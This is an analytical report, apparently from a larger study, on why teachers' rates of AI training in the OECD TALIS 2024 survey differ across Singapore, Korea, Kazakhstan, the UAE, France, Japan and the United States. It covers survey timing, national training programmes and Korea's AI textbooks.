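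Other explanations are possible, though. AI changed a great deal between 2024 and 2026, so even good training would have needed updating. The new rule also covers primary and junior college teachers, who were outside the main TALIS sample, and the ministry now lets pupils use AI from Primary 4, at about age ten. A common module is a simple way to make sure every teacher has covered the basics. The module doesn't prove that the earlier training was poor, but it makes the 76% hard to read as the share of teachers who already knew what the ministry wanted.

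If all teachers in Singapore complete the first module on time, a survey in early 2027 could find a training rate near 100%, even if each teacher has had only 45 minutes of training.

### Doubts about pupils and workload

The Singapore Ministry of Education's *Providing Guidance and Gathering Feedback for AI Use in Schools* (2026) lists questions MPs asked in May 2026 about AI's risks to pupils and demands on teachers. Kenneth Tiong asked what training and workload support would help teachers distinguish productive use of AI from shortcuts. Charlene Chen asked whether long-term studies were tracking the effects on younger pupils. Eileen Chong feared that disadvantaged pupils, with less guidance at home, might come to depend on AI more than others.

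The minister, Desmond Lee, called the worry about inequality "evergreen", meaning that it was not specific to AI, according to The Online Citizen's *Desmond Lee says AI use in schools balanced, age-appropriate with safeguards* (2026). He compared keeping AI out of classrooms to insisting on a blackboard instead of a whiteboard. The comparison misses part of the objection, which is that AI can do a pupil's homework. The ministry answered more directly in September, in a reply to a reader's letter printed as The Straits Times' *Schools guide students to use AI purposefully for learning* (2026). It said that teachers may deliberately withhold AI and must leave pupils room for "productive struggle". Training that follows this approach could lead some teachers to use AI less, so a rise in AI use would not be a good test of the training.

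The other dispute is about time. In TALIS, teachers in Singapore reported working 47 hours a week, against an OECD average of 41, and named administrative duties and marking among their main sources of stress. The Singapore Ministry of Education (2025) gives a higher figure of 53 hours a week during term time, of which about 14 are spent on classroom teaching. Training has to fit into the remaining hours, along with lesson preparation, pupil consultations and after-school activities.

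In September 2026 the MP Wan Rizal asked how the ministry knew that AI tools were making a meaningful difference to teachers' work. Syed Harun replied for the ministry that the tools help with planning, marking and messages to parents, leaving more time for pupils (*Reply to Adjournment Motion*, 2026). The reply gave no measurement of the time saved. A year earlier, a ministry spokesman had told Stomp that it tracked only how much teachers used the tools, because they would probably fill any time saved with other worthwhile work. That reasonably explains why total hours might not fall, but it doesn't show whether the tools make a meaningful difference. A sample of teachers could record how long they spend marking the same kind of assignment with and without the tools.

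Syed Harun accepted that teachers' work was becoming more complex even though their hours were stable, and said that schools could pace or even defer new national initiatives. Schools have less freedom to do this with the AI modules, since every teacher has the same two deadlines.

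## AI training for teachers in Korea

According to the OECD's country note, more than 60% of Korea's lower secondary teachers said that their training in the past year had covered AI, while 43% had used AI in their work, compared with an OECD average of 36%. At least 17% of Korean teachers had therefore received training but not used AI in their work, most likely because the government was preparing teachers for AI textbooks that did not reach classrooms until March 2025, months after the survey.

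Countries with more AI training generally have more AI use, but Korea is something of an exception. In *Exploring Effective Uses of Generative AI in Education*, a chart by the OECD's education director (Schleicher, 2026) ranks Korea 25th of 54 education systems for AI use, just below the United States.

### When Korea's teachers answered

Most education systems in the northern hemisphere collected their survey answers between about March and May 2024. Korea followed the southern hemisphere timetable, which ran from July to October, according to the OECD's *Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS) 2024 User Guide* (2025). IEA (2024), the research association that led the fieldwork, gives the start date as 1 June.

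Teachers reported on the 12 months before they answered. In Korea, this period began in June or July 2023 for the earliest respondents and ended around October 2024 for the last. The exact dates may differ because countries could adjust the timetable to their school year, as Singapore did when it started in April, although it was also on the southern timetable. Korean teachers probably answered about four months later than teachers in most other countries, which gave them more time to take a course on AI.

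The OECD rates Korea's sample "fair", the second of four grades, and Singapore's "good". The grades mostly reflect how many of the selected schools and teachers took part.

### From AI strategies to AI textbooks

Korea's government made AI part of education policy well before ChatGPT. In its National AI Strategy of December 2019, it promised AI education for the whole population, according to *韩国实施全民人工智能教育战略* (董, 2026), an article in a Chinese education newspaper. In May 2020 the education ministry called for a connected series of AI lessons from primary school to high school. These plans were mostly about what pupils should learn.

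The ministry's announcement of AI digital textbooks on 23 February 2023 made teachers more important. It would introduce the textbooks from 2025 in mathematics, English and informatics, according to a summary by AACRAO, an American association of university registrars. Seven regional education offices would each choose about 40 schools to try out educational technology first, the Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily reports. The ministry would also train a group of lead teachers called TOUCH, short for "Teachers who Upgrade Class with High-tech". These teachers would share what they knew with colleagues in their region and across the country, according to *Transforming Education Now and for the Future We Want* (Seo, 2023), a presentation from the government's education technology agency.

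### How an AI digital textbook works

An AI digital textbook is a program that pupils use on a tablet or laptop. It covers the normal curriculum but adapts the work to each pupil. For example, in a class of 12-year-olds learning to add fractions, each pupil answers a few questions, and the software uses the answers to estimate what that pupil has understood. It then gives one pupil harder problems and another an explanation of common denominators. Pupils can also ask an AI tutor for help. The teacher sees everyone's results on a dashboard and can decide whom to help first, change the tasks, or stop the class and explain again.

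Teachers need to know how to interpret what the software shows, as well as how to operate it. A dashboard might show that six pupils are stuck, but the teacher still has to work out whether they misunderstood fractions, misread the question or were guessing.

It would also have been a change from the way many teachers used technology. *기술․가정 교사의 디지털 활용 수업 영향 요인 분석* studied 176 Korean middle school teachers of technology and home economics who answered TALIS 2024, and found that they used digital tools mostly with the whole class and less for individual feedback.

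### Training before the textbooks were ready

In June 2023 the ministry planned to train 165,000 teachers of the three subjects between the second half of 2023 and the second half of 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Introduction of AI Digital Textbooks from 2025... Full Subject Utilization by 2028*. In April 2024 it announced a broader programme with a budget of 381.8 billion won for that year, roughly $280 million. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Education Invests 381.8 Billion KRW in 'Digital Education Innovation'* gives these targets:

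| Target | 2024 | 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead teachers trained | 11,500 | 34,000 |
| Priority teachers trained | 150,000 | no separate figure |
| Schools with training on site | 3,000 | 12,000 |

The ministry planned to train another 11,500 lead teachers in 2025 and 11,000 in 2026, enough for two or three in each school. It gave priority to primary teachers who would use the textbooks in 2025 and to teachers of mathematics, English and informatics, and planned to train the others later. The World Bank's *Teachers are leading an AI revolution in Korean classrooms* puts the three-year training budget at about $0.74 billion and says Korea aimed to train all its teachers in digital technology by 2026.

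Teachers would assess their own digital skills, then get a course recommendation and earn a digital badge for completing the course. Trainers would also visit schools and advise teachers on problems that came up in lessons. The newspaper lists targets for teachers and schools but not for hours of training.

In late May 2024, the large-scale training was about to start, but the textbooks were still unfinished. A teachers' union called this putting the cart before the horse, according to Asia Business Daily's *Teacher Training Held Despite Incomplete Digital Textbook Development*. The ministry replied that teachers would practise on prototypes. Prototypes are a reasonable way to learn how to plan a lesson, but they don't show teachers how the finished product works with 30 pupils.

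Some teachers still found the courses useful. One English teacher, quoted that September in Asia Business Daily's *Q&A on English Education and the Use of AI Digital Textbooks*, said the training had focused on designing lessons rather than just learning functions, and that much of it would work in schools. If most courses were like this, they could have been worth taking even if schools never got the textbooks.

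### How much of the training rate the programme explains

The plan of June 2023 covered almost exactly the same months as Korea's TALIS results, and the larger programme began shortly before or during fieldwork. Teachers who answered in October could count courses taken in the summer of 2024, while those who answered at the start of July could count only courses they had taken by then.

The programme's reach is harder to establish, because the published numbers are targets, not attendance. Suppose that 35% of lower secondary teachers teach English, mathematics or informatics, and that the ministry trained all of them in time. Suppose also that it trained every other teacher in the 3,000 schools it planned to visit in 2024, a quarter of the 12,000 on its list. The AI training rate would then be

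35% + 0.25 × 65% ≈ 51%.

This overstates the programme's reach, since some visits must have come after the survey, but the result is still below 60%. The remaining teachers would have had to learn about AI from colleagues, through courses from regional education offices, or on their own. The calculation assumes that the three subjects account for 35% of all teachers. If they accounted for half, the result would be about 63%.

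Better evidence comes from primary schools, since Korea was the only country in which primary teachers reported more AI training than lower secondary teachers. The programme would explain this, because it gave priority to primary teachers, most of whom teach several subjects and so would have had to use the textbooks. If Korea's high rate had come mainly from teachers experimenting with chatbots, primary teachers would probably have reported less training than lower secondary teachers, as they tended to elsewhere. The programme therefore probably accounts for much of the 60%, but its targets are too uncertain to show that it accounts for all of it.

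### Why fewer teachers used AI

A teacher who practised on a prototype of the textbook in August 2024 and answered TALIS in September would count as trained in AI. They could not yet have used the textbook with pupils, so they would count as an AI user only if they had tried another tool, such as ChatGPT.

Among Korean teachers who had not used AI, 52% said their school lacked the infrastructure for it, compared with an OECD average of 37%. In May 2024, the Ministry of Education announced 96.3 billion won for digital infrastructure, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Education Invests 96.3 Billion KRW to Establish Foundation*.

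An even larger share of non-users, 76%, said they lacked the knowledge and skills to teach with AI. They made up about 43% of all teachers (76% of the 57% who had not used it). Since fewer than 40% of teachers had no AI training, at least 3% of all teachers must have had some and still felt unable to teach with AI. The true share is probably higher, because it would be as low as 3% only if every untrained teacher were among the 43%.

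Korean teachers were also less positive about their training in general. Only 43% said it had improved their teaching, compared with 55% across the OECD. They spent six hours a week on administrative work, twice the average, which left less time to try out what they had learned.

*TALIS 2024 한국 초등교사의 AI 관련 전문성 개발 참여 경험과 교육적 활용* (2026) analyses survey answers from 3,123 Korean primary teachers and finds that those with AI training were more likely to use AI at all, but less likely to use it for several specific tasks, including planning lessons and marking. It suggests that training centred on tools may not carry over into teaching, and recommends more practice in schools and a public AI platform.

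A less worrying explanation is that training may persuade hesitant teachers to try AI once or twice. TALIS figures on specific tasks cover only teachers who use AI, so adding these light users would lower the average for trained users even if the training had made nobody's teaching worse.

### The argument over the textbooks

Lee Ju-ho, the education minister who introduced the textbooks, wanted them to reduce inequality and families' spending on private lessons. That spending had reached a record 26 trillion won ($20 billion) in one year, according to Asia News Network's *Minister turns to AI classes to cool competition in education*. Every pupil would have an AI tutor, including those whose parents couldn't afford a human one, and teachers could give more attention to pupils' social needs.

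This could help pupils who had no tutor, but it is less clear that it would reduce spending on private lessons. Korean parents pay for them largely because their children are competing for places at prestigious universities, and giving everyone the same AI tutor doesn't change the number of places. Families could keep paying for human tutors to stay ahead.

Critics objected to the speed of the plan. World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025) remarks that nobody wants to be the guinea pig. The ministry had chosen roughly 300 lead schools, but they were to start with other educational software, so their experience could provide little evidence about the textbooks.

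Many parents were more concerned about screen time. *AI textbooks turmoil continues ahead of implementation in South Korea* (Choi, 2024) describes continuing controversy in August 2024 over privacy and pupils' dependence on digital devices. Lee replied that the textbooks were about more than bringing devices into the classroom, and promised teachers full support. Good teaching might well limit aimless screen use, but it does not protect the data that the software needs to collect on each pupil to adapt the work.

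The 2024 budgets for training and infrastructure came to 478 billion won, assuming they did not overlap, before schools had paid for any textbooks. That is less than 2% of what families spent on private lessons, so even a small reduction in that spending would have offset it. This comparison supports the ministry's case only if the textbooks replace some private lessons.

In December 2024 the National Assembly passed a bill that would let school principals decide whether to use the textbooks. Lee objected that this would cause "significant confusion" in schools that had been preparing. By then the training had become a reason to continue with the textbooks, although it began before anyone knew how well they would work.

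### The textbooks lose their status

In late 2024, the ministry presented 76 approved AI textbooks to reporters. Third, fourth and seventh graders and first-year high school students were to use them from March 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *AI textbook in classrooms*. The acting president vetoed the Assembly's bill on the textbooks in January, but the ministry still let schools decide whether to use them that year. About a third adopted them in the first term.

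In August 2025 the textbooks lost their legal status as textbooks and became "educational material", which schools do not have to use. 박 (2026) reports in *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접*, an article in a Korean technology newspaper, that publishers that had hired developers and invested heavily have struggled to recover their money. Several have cut staff. One publisher, Visang Education, spent 37% less on research in the first three quarters of 2026 than a year earlier, even though its sales and profits rose. By late November 2026 the government had no new policy to support the industry, and a bill to do so had stalled.

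### Training after the textbooks

In November 2025 the new education minister, Choi Gyojin, announced a plan for AI education at every stage of life. New AI support centres would train teachers, pupils and parents, starting with three regional education offices in 2026 and reaching all 17 by 2028, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea to foster AI talent across all stages of life*. The plan would also increase the number of schools with extra AI and computing lessons from 730 to 2,000 by 2028, according to Asia Business Daily's *Minister Choi Gyojin*.

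The ministry also kept the idea of lead teachers. It scheduled a course for 10,000 of them between 23 June and 7 August 2026, according to *교육부, AI 수업 이끌 교사 1만명 키운다…선도교사 양성 연수* (송, 2026). That is close to the 11,000 in the 2024 plan for the same year, but the course now aims to prepare teachers to use AI in lessons generally. The ministry is also having teachers write textbooks about AI for 16 subjects, which schools will use from March 2028 (*인공지능(AI) 교과, 교원이 주도하여 교육자료부터 인정교과서까지 만든다* (교육부, 2026) describes a workshop for the writers).

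Some regions have their own platforms and now train teachers to use them. Gangwon province relaunched its platform in March 2026 and planned training sessions for teachers across the province in April, according to Asia Business Daily's *Future Education with AI* (2026).

Teachers still lack time. In September 2026 a series produced with a national teachers' federation argued that, before adding new tools, schools should make sure teachers have time to meet pupils and give feedback. The headline of 송 (2026), *학생 200명 맡고 '맞춤 피드백' 하라니*, refers to a teacher expected to give personal feedback to each of 200 pupils. At five minutes per pupil, one round would take almost 17 hours, nearly as long as the 18.7 hours a week that full-time Korean teachers spend teaching.

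North Jeolla province plans to offer AI training to all its teachers in 2027. *전북교육청, 모든 교원 'AI 교육역량' 높인다* (박, 2026) reports that the basic course will begin with when to use AI and when not to. Teachers will practise in person in groups of about 20, and each will finish something to use at school. To measure success, the province will test teachers' skills before and after every course rather than rely on completion numbers. The first regional courses start in March 2027.

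## AI training for teachers in Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates

In both Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), more than 60% of teachers in TALIS 2024 had been trained in AI, but the two school systems have little in common. Teachers in Kazakhstan already did far more training than most of their colleagues abroad, so AI could be added to their existing programme. The UAE has had a national AI strategy since 2017, but most of its pupils attend private schools, which choose and pay their own staff.

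The UAE also had the highest share of teachers using AI in the survey, at about 75%, slightly ahead of Singapore. Kazakhstan came eighth with 59%, according to The Astana Times' *OECD Survey Shows Notable Progress in Kazakhstan’s Education System*. Given the share trained in each country, at least 35% of teachers in the UAE and at least 19% in Kazakhstan must have both used AI and had training in it.

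According to the IEA, systems on the northern hemisphere timetable could start collecting answers on 1 February 2024, and 40 of the 48 had finished by early July. If Kazakhstan and the UAE followed this timetable, which suits their school years, their teachers answered between February and about early July 2024. Teachers reported on the 12 months before they answered, so training before February 2023 could not count. These dates are approximate because some systems got extra time.

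### Why Kazakh teachers train so much

In 2011, experienced teachers in Kazakhstan with a degree earned 25% to 30% of the average salary of similarly qualified workers in other sectors, according to national data in an OECD country profile. Across the OECD, the comparable figure was 91%. A new pay model in Kazakhstan raised secondary teachers' salaries by 19.3% in 2016.

The 2019 Law on the Status of the Teacher went further, doubling school teachers' salaries, extending their annual leave to 56 days and reducing their administrative work, according to The Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan Among Top 5 Countries for Teacher Salary Satisfaction*. The share of teachers satisfied with their pay has risen from 39% to 71%. The article also reports that weekly teaching hours fell from 50 to 36, but The Astana Times gives those figures for teachers' whole working week. This is much more plausible, since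 50 hours of lessons a week would leave almost no time for preparation or marking.

A shorter week makes it easier to fit in training. In Kazakhstan, 34% of teachers said that other commitments left them too little time for it, compared with 63% across the OECD. Clashes with their work schedule were reported by 26%, compared with almost 60%. Cost was the most common barrier, reported by 40%, which was also below the OECD average.

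Teachers also have a financial reason to keep training, because a periodic assessment called attestation decides their qualification category, and a higher category brings higher pay. Schools also connect evaluation with training. Over 90% of Kazakh teachers are offered a development or training plan, compared with just under half on average, according to International Education News' *High satisfaction, high demands and changing demographics* (2025). This may be why so few of them complain of a lack of incentives.

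The law of 2019 cannot be the main reason for all this training, because Kazakh teachers were already doing six types of activity a year in 2018. In 2024 they were still among the busiest, in a group of seven systems where teachers averaged between 6 and 7.3 types. With that much training, AI doesn't have to come up often to reach most teachers. If each activity had the same independent chance of covering AI, a teacher who did six would need a chance of only 14% per activity to have a 60% chance of meeting the topic at least once:

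1 − (1 − 0.14)⁶ ≈ 0.60.

In reality, the chances are not independent, because a teacher interested in AI will look for it repeatedly. Still, Kazakhstan could have passed 60% without a large programme devoted to AI.

### What Orleu's courses can explain

Orleu, Kazakhstan's national centre for teachers' professional development, can reach teachers across the country and now offers a mass online course on generative AI. Orleu's *Differentiated support for teachers* describes the course, which the centre developed with a UNESCO institute for information technology in education. Teachers learn to use AI to plan lessons, write materials and make visual aids, and they practise writing prompts, the instructions they give a chatbot.

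Orleu gives neither a start date for this course nor a number of participants, so it can't be counted as a cause of the 2024 rate. The figures it does publish are mostly for other training, much of it in 2025:

| Orleu programme | Teachers |
|---|---|
| Target Schools, basic level, online (2025) | 6,671 |
| Target Schools, core level (2025) | 4,648 |
| Target Schools, advanced level (2025) | 9,163 |
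| Online course for "Keleshek Mektepteri" schools | 6,757 |
| Financial literacy, with the National Bank | 5,627 |

These numbers indicate roughly how many teachers Orleu can train in about a year. The three levels of the Target Schools project, which covers 943 schools, reached about 20,500 teachers in 2025, assuming nobody took more than one. An AI course on that scale would reach many teachers, but TALIS does not record who provided the training, so the 60% could include Orleu courses, school workshops, company-run sessions and videos about ChatGPT that teachers watched on their own, in any proportion.

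Orleu can also measure what teachers learn, as it did for the financial literacy course. It reports an average knowledge gain of 22.5% and a score of about 4.3 out of 5 for teachers' confidence in applying what they had learned. The same measurements for the AI course would be better evidence of its value than an attendance figure.

### How Kazakh teachers used AI

More than 7,000 teachers and 369 principals in Kazakhstan took part in TALIS. This is well above the standard sample, so sampling error should be smaller than in most countries. The teachers who used AI reported using it for many different tasks. The table compares them with AI users in Singapore, where more teachers used AI.

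| Use of AI, among teachers who used it | Kazakhstan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about or summarising a topic | 87% | 77% |
| Planning lessons and activities | 79% | 65% |
| Helping pupils practise skills | 76% | 40% |
| Reviewing data on pupils | 66% | 28% |
| Supporting pupils with special educational needs | 65% | 16% |
| Writing feedback or messages to parents | 59% | 69% |

The figure for reviewing data is the most surprising. It means that about 39% of all teachers in Kazakhstan used AI for this purpose (66% of 59%), compared with 21% in Singapore and 9% across the OECD. Kazakh teachers may have been that far ahead, or they may be readier than teachers elsewhere to answer yes to such questions. They may also have counted ordinary school software that charts pupils' marks, since the survey's definition of AI includes learning analytics. If so, some of them probably counted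 training on that software too, and the training rate would be a weaker measure of chatbot training than it seems.

More than 60% of teachers in both Kazakhstan and Korea had been trained in AI, but Kazakhstan looks better prepared on one measure. Among Kazakh teachers who had not used AI, 51% said they lacked the skills. They made up about 21% of all teachers, compared with 43% in Korea. Korean teachers had been training for textbooks that did not exist yet, while a Kazakh teacher who learned to plan a lesson with a chatbot could try it the next day.

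Equipment was a bigger problem for Kazakh teachers. Of those who had not used AI, 61% said their school lacked the infrastructure for it, against an OECD average of 37%. The teachers who said this make up a quarter of all teachers in Kazakhstan, and more training would not help them much.

In TALIS, 64% of teachers in Kazakhstan said that their training had improved their teaching, compared with 55% across the OECD. Yet 47% reported a high need for more training in using digital resources, more than twice the OECD average, and the increase since 2018 was among the largest in the survey. The OECD (2025) also finds that more than 40% of Kazakh teachers reported a high need for training in subject knowledge, teaching methods and assessment, and a similar share did so for special educational needs. Teachers seem to want more training of nearly every kind, so the demand for digital training doesn't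 show that the digital courses were especially poor.

Better evidence would have to come from within Kazakhstan. *Various aspects of the need for professional development of teachers in Kazakhstan* uses the 2018 survey to compare needs by age, experience, qualification level and language of instruction. According to the study, there is a lack of local research on the specific skills that teachers want to strengthen. Repeating the comparison with the 2024 data could show whether teachers in higher qualification categories had more AI training, as would be expected if attestation drives that training.

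### Kazakhstan's turn to AI in 2024

Kazakhstan's government made AI a more explicit priority in 2024, when it adopted a plan to develop the technology from 2024 to 2029. That August, the annual national teachers' summit focused mainly on digitalising education and introducing AI. More than 500,000 people took part, according to El.kz's *Republican August Summit of Teachers 2024 started in Kazakhstan*, and the programme included master classes and an exhibition of AI products for schools.

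The summit took place a few weeks too late to affect Kazakhstan's survey, which followed the northern timetable. A teacher who attended a master class on AI at the summit could reasonably have called it professional learning. If Kazakhstan had run the survey in September, when Korea was still running it, the summit alone might have noticeably raised the share of teachers reporting AI training.

### Training in the UAE before the survey

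The UAE made AI a national priority in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released, when it announced an AI strategy with goals for 2031. The strategy's objectives include building up AI talent and research, and the education ministry's plans for schools and universities contribute to these, according to ORF Middle East, a think tank. However, a national objective does not guarantee that a particular school will hold workshops for its teachers.

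Emirati teachers were used to regular training before then. Khaleej Times reports that 92% of lower secondary teachers in Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, had done some professional development in the year before the TALIS 2013 survey, which covered both public and private schools there.

In a study by Educational Testing Service, an American non-profit, 94 public and private school teachers described the obstacles they faced. Richard Tannenbaum, who managed the organisation's research, said these included "a lack of opportunities to learn, grow and develop professionally", according to The National's *UAE teachers need more support and a clear career path, study finds*. Ninety-four teachers are too few to represent the country, but their complaint is compatible with the high participation in Abu Dhabi, since teachers can attend many courses without finding them useful for their careers.

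The results were more favourable by 2024, when teachers in the UAE were among the most likely in the survey to say that training had improved their teaching. Like teachers in Kazakhstan, they took part in an average of at least six types of training activity a year, much of it in their own schools. Over 75% of teachers who had recently joined a school had gone through a formal induction programme. More than 30% of teachers with over ten years' experience had an assigned mentor, compared with 5% across the OECD. The UAE also had the highest share of teachers with training in multicultural or multilingual teaching, as one would expect with staff and pupils from so many countries.

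Mentors and induction programmes can spread a new tool quickly. For example, a new science teacher might learn during induction that the department drafts its worksheets with a chatbot, and a mentor might then help them check the results. That would count as AI training in TALIS even if the ministry had never offered a course.

### How much the government can explain

The UAE's Ministry of Education oversees public and private schools, but the government fully finances only the public ones (Alzaabi, Alnuaimi and colleagues, 2024, *United Arab Emirates*). The government also organises training weeks for public school teachers and can decide what they do in them. Private schools mostly recruit teachers from abroad and plan their own training. The UAE has phased in a teaching licence for both sectors, which gives the government some influence over who teaches in private schools, but the licence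 does not by itself ensure that a school's training covers AI.

The survey's results must include private schools. TALIS allowed countries to leave out no more than 5% of their lower secondary teachers, and the UAE is not among the exceptions that the OECD (2025) lists. It is therefore possible to work out how many private school teachers must have had AI training for the national rate to reach 60%, even if every single public school teacher had some:

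| Share of teachers in private schools | Most that public schools could add to the national rate | Share of private school teachers who must have had training |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 points | 0% |
| 50% | 50 points | at least 20% |
| 60% | 40 points | at least 33% |
| 70% | 30 points | at least 43% |

Universal training in public schools is an extreme assumption. If 80% of public school teachers had AI training and private schools employed 70% of all teachers, just over half of private school teachers would also need to have been trained to produce the overall rate. The ministry's own courses cannot account for the whole rate unless private schools employ far fewer teachers than their share of pupils suggests.

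Government policy may still have had an indirect effect. Private schools in a country that advertises its AI ambitions have good reason to show parents that their teachers can use AI. School companies also have commercial reasons. Dubai-listed Taaleem, for example, has increased its investment in education technology, according to MENA Startup Digest's *UAE Teachers Emerge As Global Leaders In Classroom AI Adoption*.

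Recruitment from abroad also makes the Emirati rate harder to interpret. A teacher who took an AI course in Manchester in June 2023, moved to Dubai in August and answered TALIS the following spring would have raised the rate, even though Emirati policy had nothing to do with the training. There can't be enough such teachers to explain the 60% figure.

Emirati teachers were unusually comfortable with AI. In the survey, 87% agreed that it helps with lesson plans, compared with around 50% across the OECD. Among the roughly one-quarter who had not used it, fewer than 20% said they felt overwhelmed by having to bring new technology into their teaching, which is less than 5% of all Emirati teachers.

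### Emirati programmes after the survey

MENA Startup Digest attributes teachers' high AI use in the United Arab Emirates to the country's national strategy, citing the new AI curriculum and its plan to train 1,000 teachers as an example. The government announced that curriculum in 2025, so it cannot have contributed to the AI use that teachers reported in 2024, although the wider strategy may have.

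It also has a different purpose from the training TALIS measures. The survey item is about using AI for teaching and learning in any subject. In the curriculum, pupils study AI itself, so their teachers need to be able to explain how it works and where it goes wrong. A geography teacher who wants help with marking needs a different course. Training another 1,000 teachers would also barely change the national rate in a country with tens of thousands of them.

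Two other programmes are for teachers more generally. In 2024 the crown prince of Dubai announced AI training for teachers. The emirate's AI centre and its private school regulator organised the programme, which offered sessions in person and online, and up to 1 million dirhams (about $270,000) in awards for the ten educators who made the best use of AI. Since the awards were due in April 2025, most of the training probably came too late for TALIS. The programme is notable mainly for offering private school teachers government-backed AI training.

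The other programme, Horizons, is larger. The Emirates College for Advanced Education developed it with the ministry and announced it at a technology fair in October 2025. Its first phase aims to train 5,000 educators in seven areas, including the basics of AI, ethics and practical applications, according to Asia Education Review's *UAE Launches Horizons Program to Train Teachers in AI*. The number who complete the training could be quite different from this target.

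*Exploring AI integration in United Arab Emirates’ teacher education* (2026) raises concerns about academic integrity and the loss of critical thinking and human contact, and recommends that colleges that prepare new teachers revise their policies to match the country's digital ambitions. If those policies still lagged in 2026, the 2017 strategy had not reached every part of the education system, and it is risky to assume that it had reached most classrooms by 2024.

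### Two routes to a high rate

Kazakhstan relies on teachers taking a lot of training. Evaluation and pay grades give them reasons to keep taking courses, and any topic that becomes popular with course providers soon reaches most teachers. The same happened with training in supporting pupils' social and emotional learning, which more than four in five Kazakh teachers had received, compared with half across the OECD. But a teacher can take several short introductions to AI and still not know how to use it well in a lesson.

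Teachers in the UAE also received a lot of training overall, and more than four in five had training in social and emotional learning. The country's AI strategy may therefore have added less than its prominence suggests. It could have made AI an obvious topic for schools that were going to train their teachers anyway. This costs the government little, but it leaves the content to hundreds of separate employers, and pupils in schools that can't afford good training would benefit least.

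The TALIS data could help to separate these explanations, because principals report whether their school is publicly or privately managed. If Emirati public schools had a much higher AI training rate than private ones, the ministry's courses would probably be a major reason. Similar rates would suggest a cause common to both sectors, such as the national enthusiasm for AI or the habit of frequent training. For Kazakhstan, it would be useful to compare teachers who did many types of training activity with those who did few. If even the second group had a high rate of AI training, AI must have been a deliberate priority in Kazakh teacher training before the summit of August 2024.

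## AI training for teachers in France, Japan and the United States

The four education systems with the highest rates of AI training could add AI to training that already reached most of their teachers. France, Japan and the United States could do this only partly, each for a different reason.

France had the lowest AI training rate in TALIS, at 9%. In the United States, two in five teachers reported AI training, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Teaching Workforce* (2026), a conference paper based on the survey. That is close to the OECD average of 38%. Japan's rate is between those of France and the top four. It is probably above 16%, because the OECD describes only France and the French Community of Belgium as particularly low.

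Japanese teachers answered the OECD's TALIS 2024 survey between mid-February and mid-March 2024, according to the education ministry (MEXT)'s summary of the results, *OECD国際教員指導環境調査（TALIS）2024報告書のポイント* (2025). France and the United States probably followed the same northern hemisphere timetable as Japan.

| | France | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training rate | 9% | between 9% and 60% | about 40% |
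| AI use rate | 14% | 17% | about 40% |
| Teachers answered in | spring 2024 (probably) | February to March 2024 | spring 2024 (probably) |

A course in autumn 2023 could therefore count in all three countries, and a course in autumn 2024 in none of them.

### How much French teachers train

The French state employs the teachers and sets the curriculum. The education ministry oversees Réseau Canopé, a national operator for in-service training, which commissioned Ipsos bva's teacher survey on training, *Baromètre sur la formation continue des enseignants* (2025). Regional education authorities also run courses. In principle, the ministry has much the same means as Singapore's to introduce every teacher to a new topic.

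French secondary teachers spend little time in training. According to DEPP (2025), the ministry's statistics department, the share of public primary school teachers attending training rose from 60.7% in 2015–16 to 84.0% in the latest year, and those who attended spent an average of 3.9 days on it. In a second series, apparently for secondary teachers, the share fell from 72.1% to 68.6%, and those who attended averaged 3.1 days. That is about 2.1 days a year across all secondary teachers, including those who did none (68.6% of 3.1), or about 13 hours if a training day lasts six hours. Singapore's teachers are entitled to 100 hours, although they may take fewer.

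The two groups differ partly because primary teachers' conditions of service set aside 18 hours a year for training and related meetings, while secondary teachers have no fixed number.

France's low AI rate also fits a wider pattern. A chart in the OECD's TALIS report compares participation in training on eight topics, and France ranks last in four: AI, digital tools, classroom management, and teaching in multicultural or multilingual settings. The low AI rate therefore seems to mostly reflect how little training French teachers do overall, rather than a cause specific to AI, such as hostility to chatbots.

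In France, 71% of teachers said in the TALIS survey that other commitments left them no time for training. Long working hours do not explain this, since full-time teachers there work 38.7 hours a week, compared with an OECD average of 41. The OECD country note also reports that 56% saw a lack of relevant courses as a barrier, and that only 35% thought their recent training had improved their teaching, against 55% across the OECD. Teachers who expect little from a course are more likely to feel that they have no time for it.

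Low demand may also have played some part. In France, 24% of teachers reported a high need for training in AI, against an average of 29%. Only 9% had received any, so between 15% (24 − 9) and 24% of teachers reported a high need and had no training. The OECD average for this group is almost 20%, so France could have about as much unmet demand as other countries despite having the least training.

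### AI courses in France before the survey

France had a course on AI for teachers before the survey. It was part of AI4T ("artificial intelligence for and by teachers"), a European project that trained working teachers in France, Italy, Slovenia and other countries with money from the European Commission. The French participants filled in a questionnaire in November and December 2022, around the time ChatGPT was released. In AI4T's published results, 7% of them rated their knowledge of AI as good or very good, 44% as fairly good, and 49% as poor to some degree.

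The training came after that questionnaire, so some of it may have fallen within the survey window. But AI4T was also an experiment, and Cnesco (2024), a French centre for research on schools, evaluated its effects on the teachers selected for it. Such a trial can show whether a course is worth offering to everyone, but it reaches too few teachers to change a national rate. The evaluation came out in May 2024, when the survey was ending or already over.

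The state had also paid companies to develop AI tools for schools, mainly to help younger primary pupils with French and mathematics. In its 2024 report on AI in education, the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, described the tools' success as mixed and noted a lack of trust around AI in schools. The tools gave lower secondary teachers little reason to take a course, whereas their counterparts in Singapore could use some of their ministry's own tools in almost any subject.

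In France, 14% of teachers had used AI and 9% had received training in it in the past year, so at least 5% had used it without any training in that period. Of the 86% who had not used AI, 79% said they lacked the knowledge and skills to teach with it. That is about 68% of all French teachers.

### France after the survey

The main French measures date from 2025. In February the education minister, Élisabeth Borne, announced €20 million for an AI assistant for teachers, due in the 2026–27 school year. In June the ministry published a national framework for AI in education, which allows pupils to use generative AI in class from about age 13, under a teacher's supervision. The ministry also planned short online AI courses for pupils on Pix, the national platform for testing digital skills.

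These measures set out what teachers may do and include a promised tool, but they don't set aside any time for training. The framework could still help indirectly, since some teachers may have avoided AI because they did not know whether they were allowed to use it with a class.

In April 2026, the ministry added a guide by its Direction du numérique pour l'éducation, *Intelligence artificielle et éducation*. Of its 74 entries, 28 are about teaching and training and 23 are about public policy. A teacher who studied the guide on their own could reasonably report that as AI training in the next TALIS, due in 2030.

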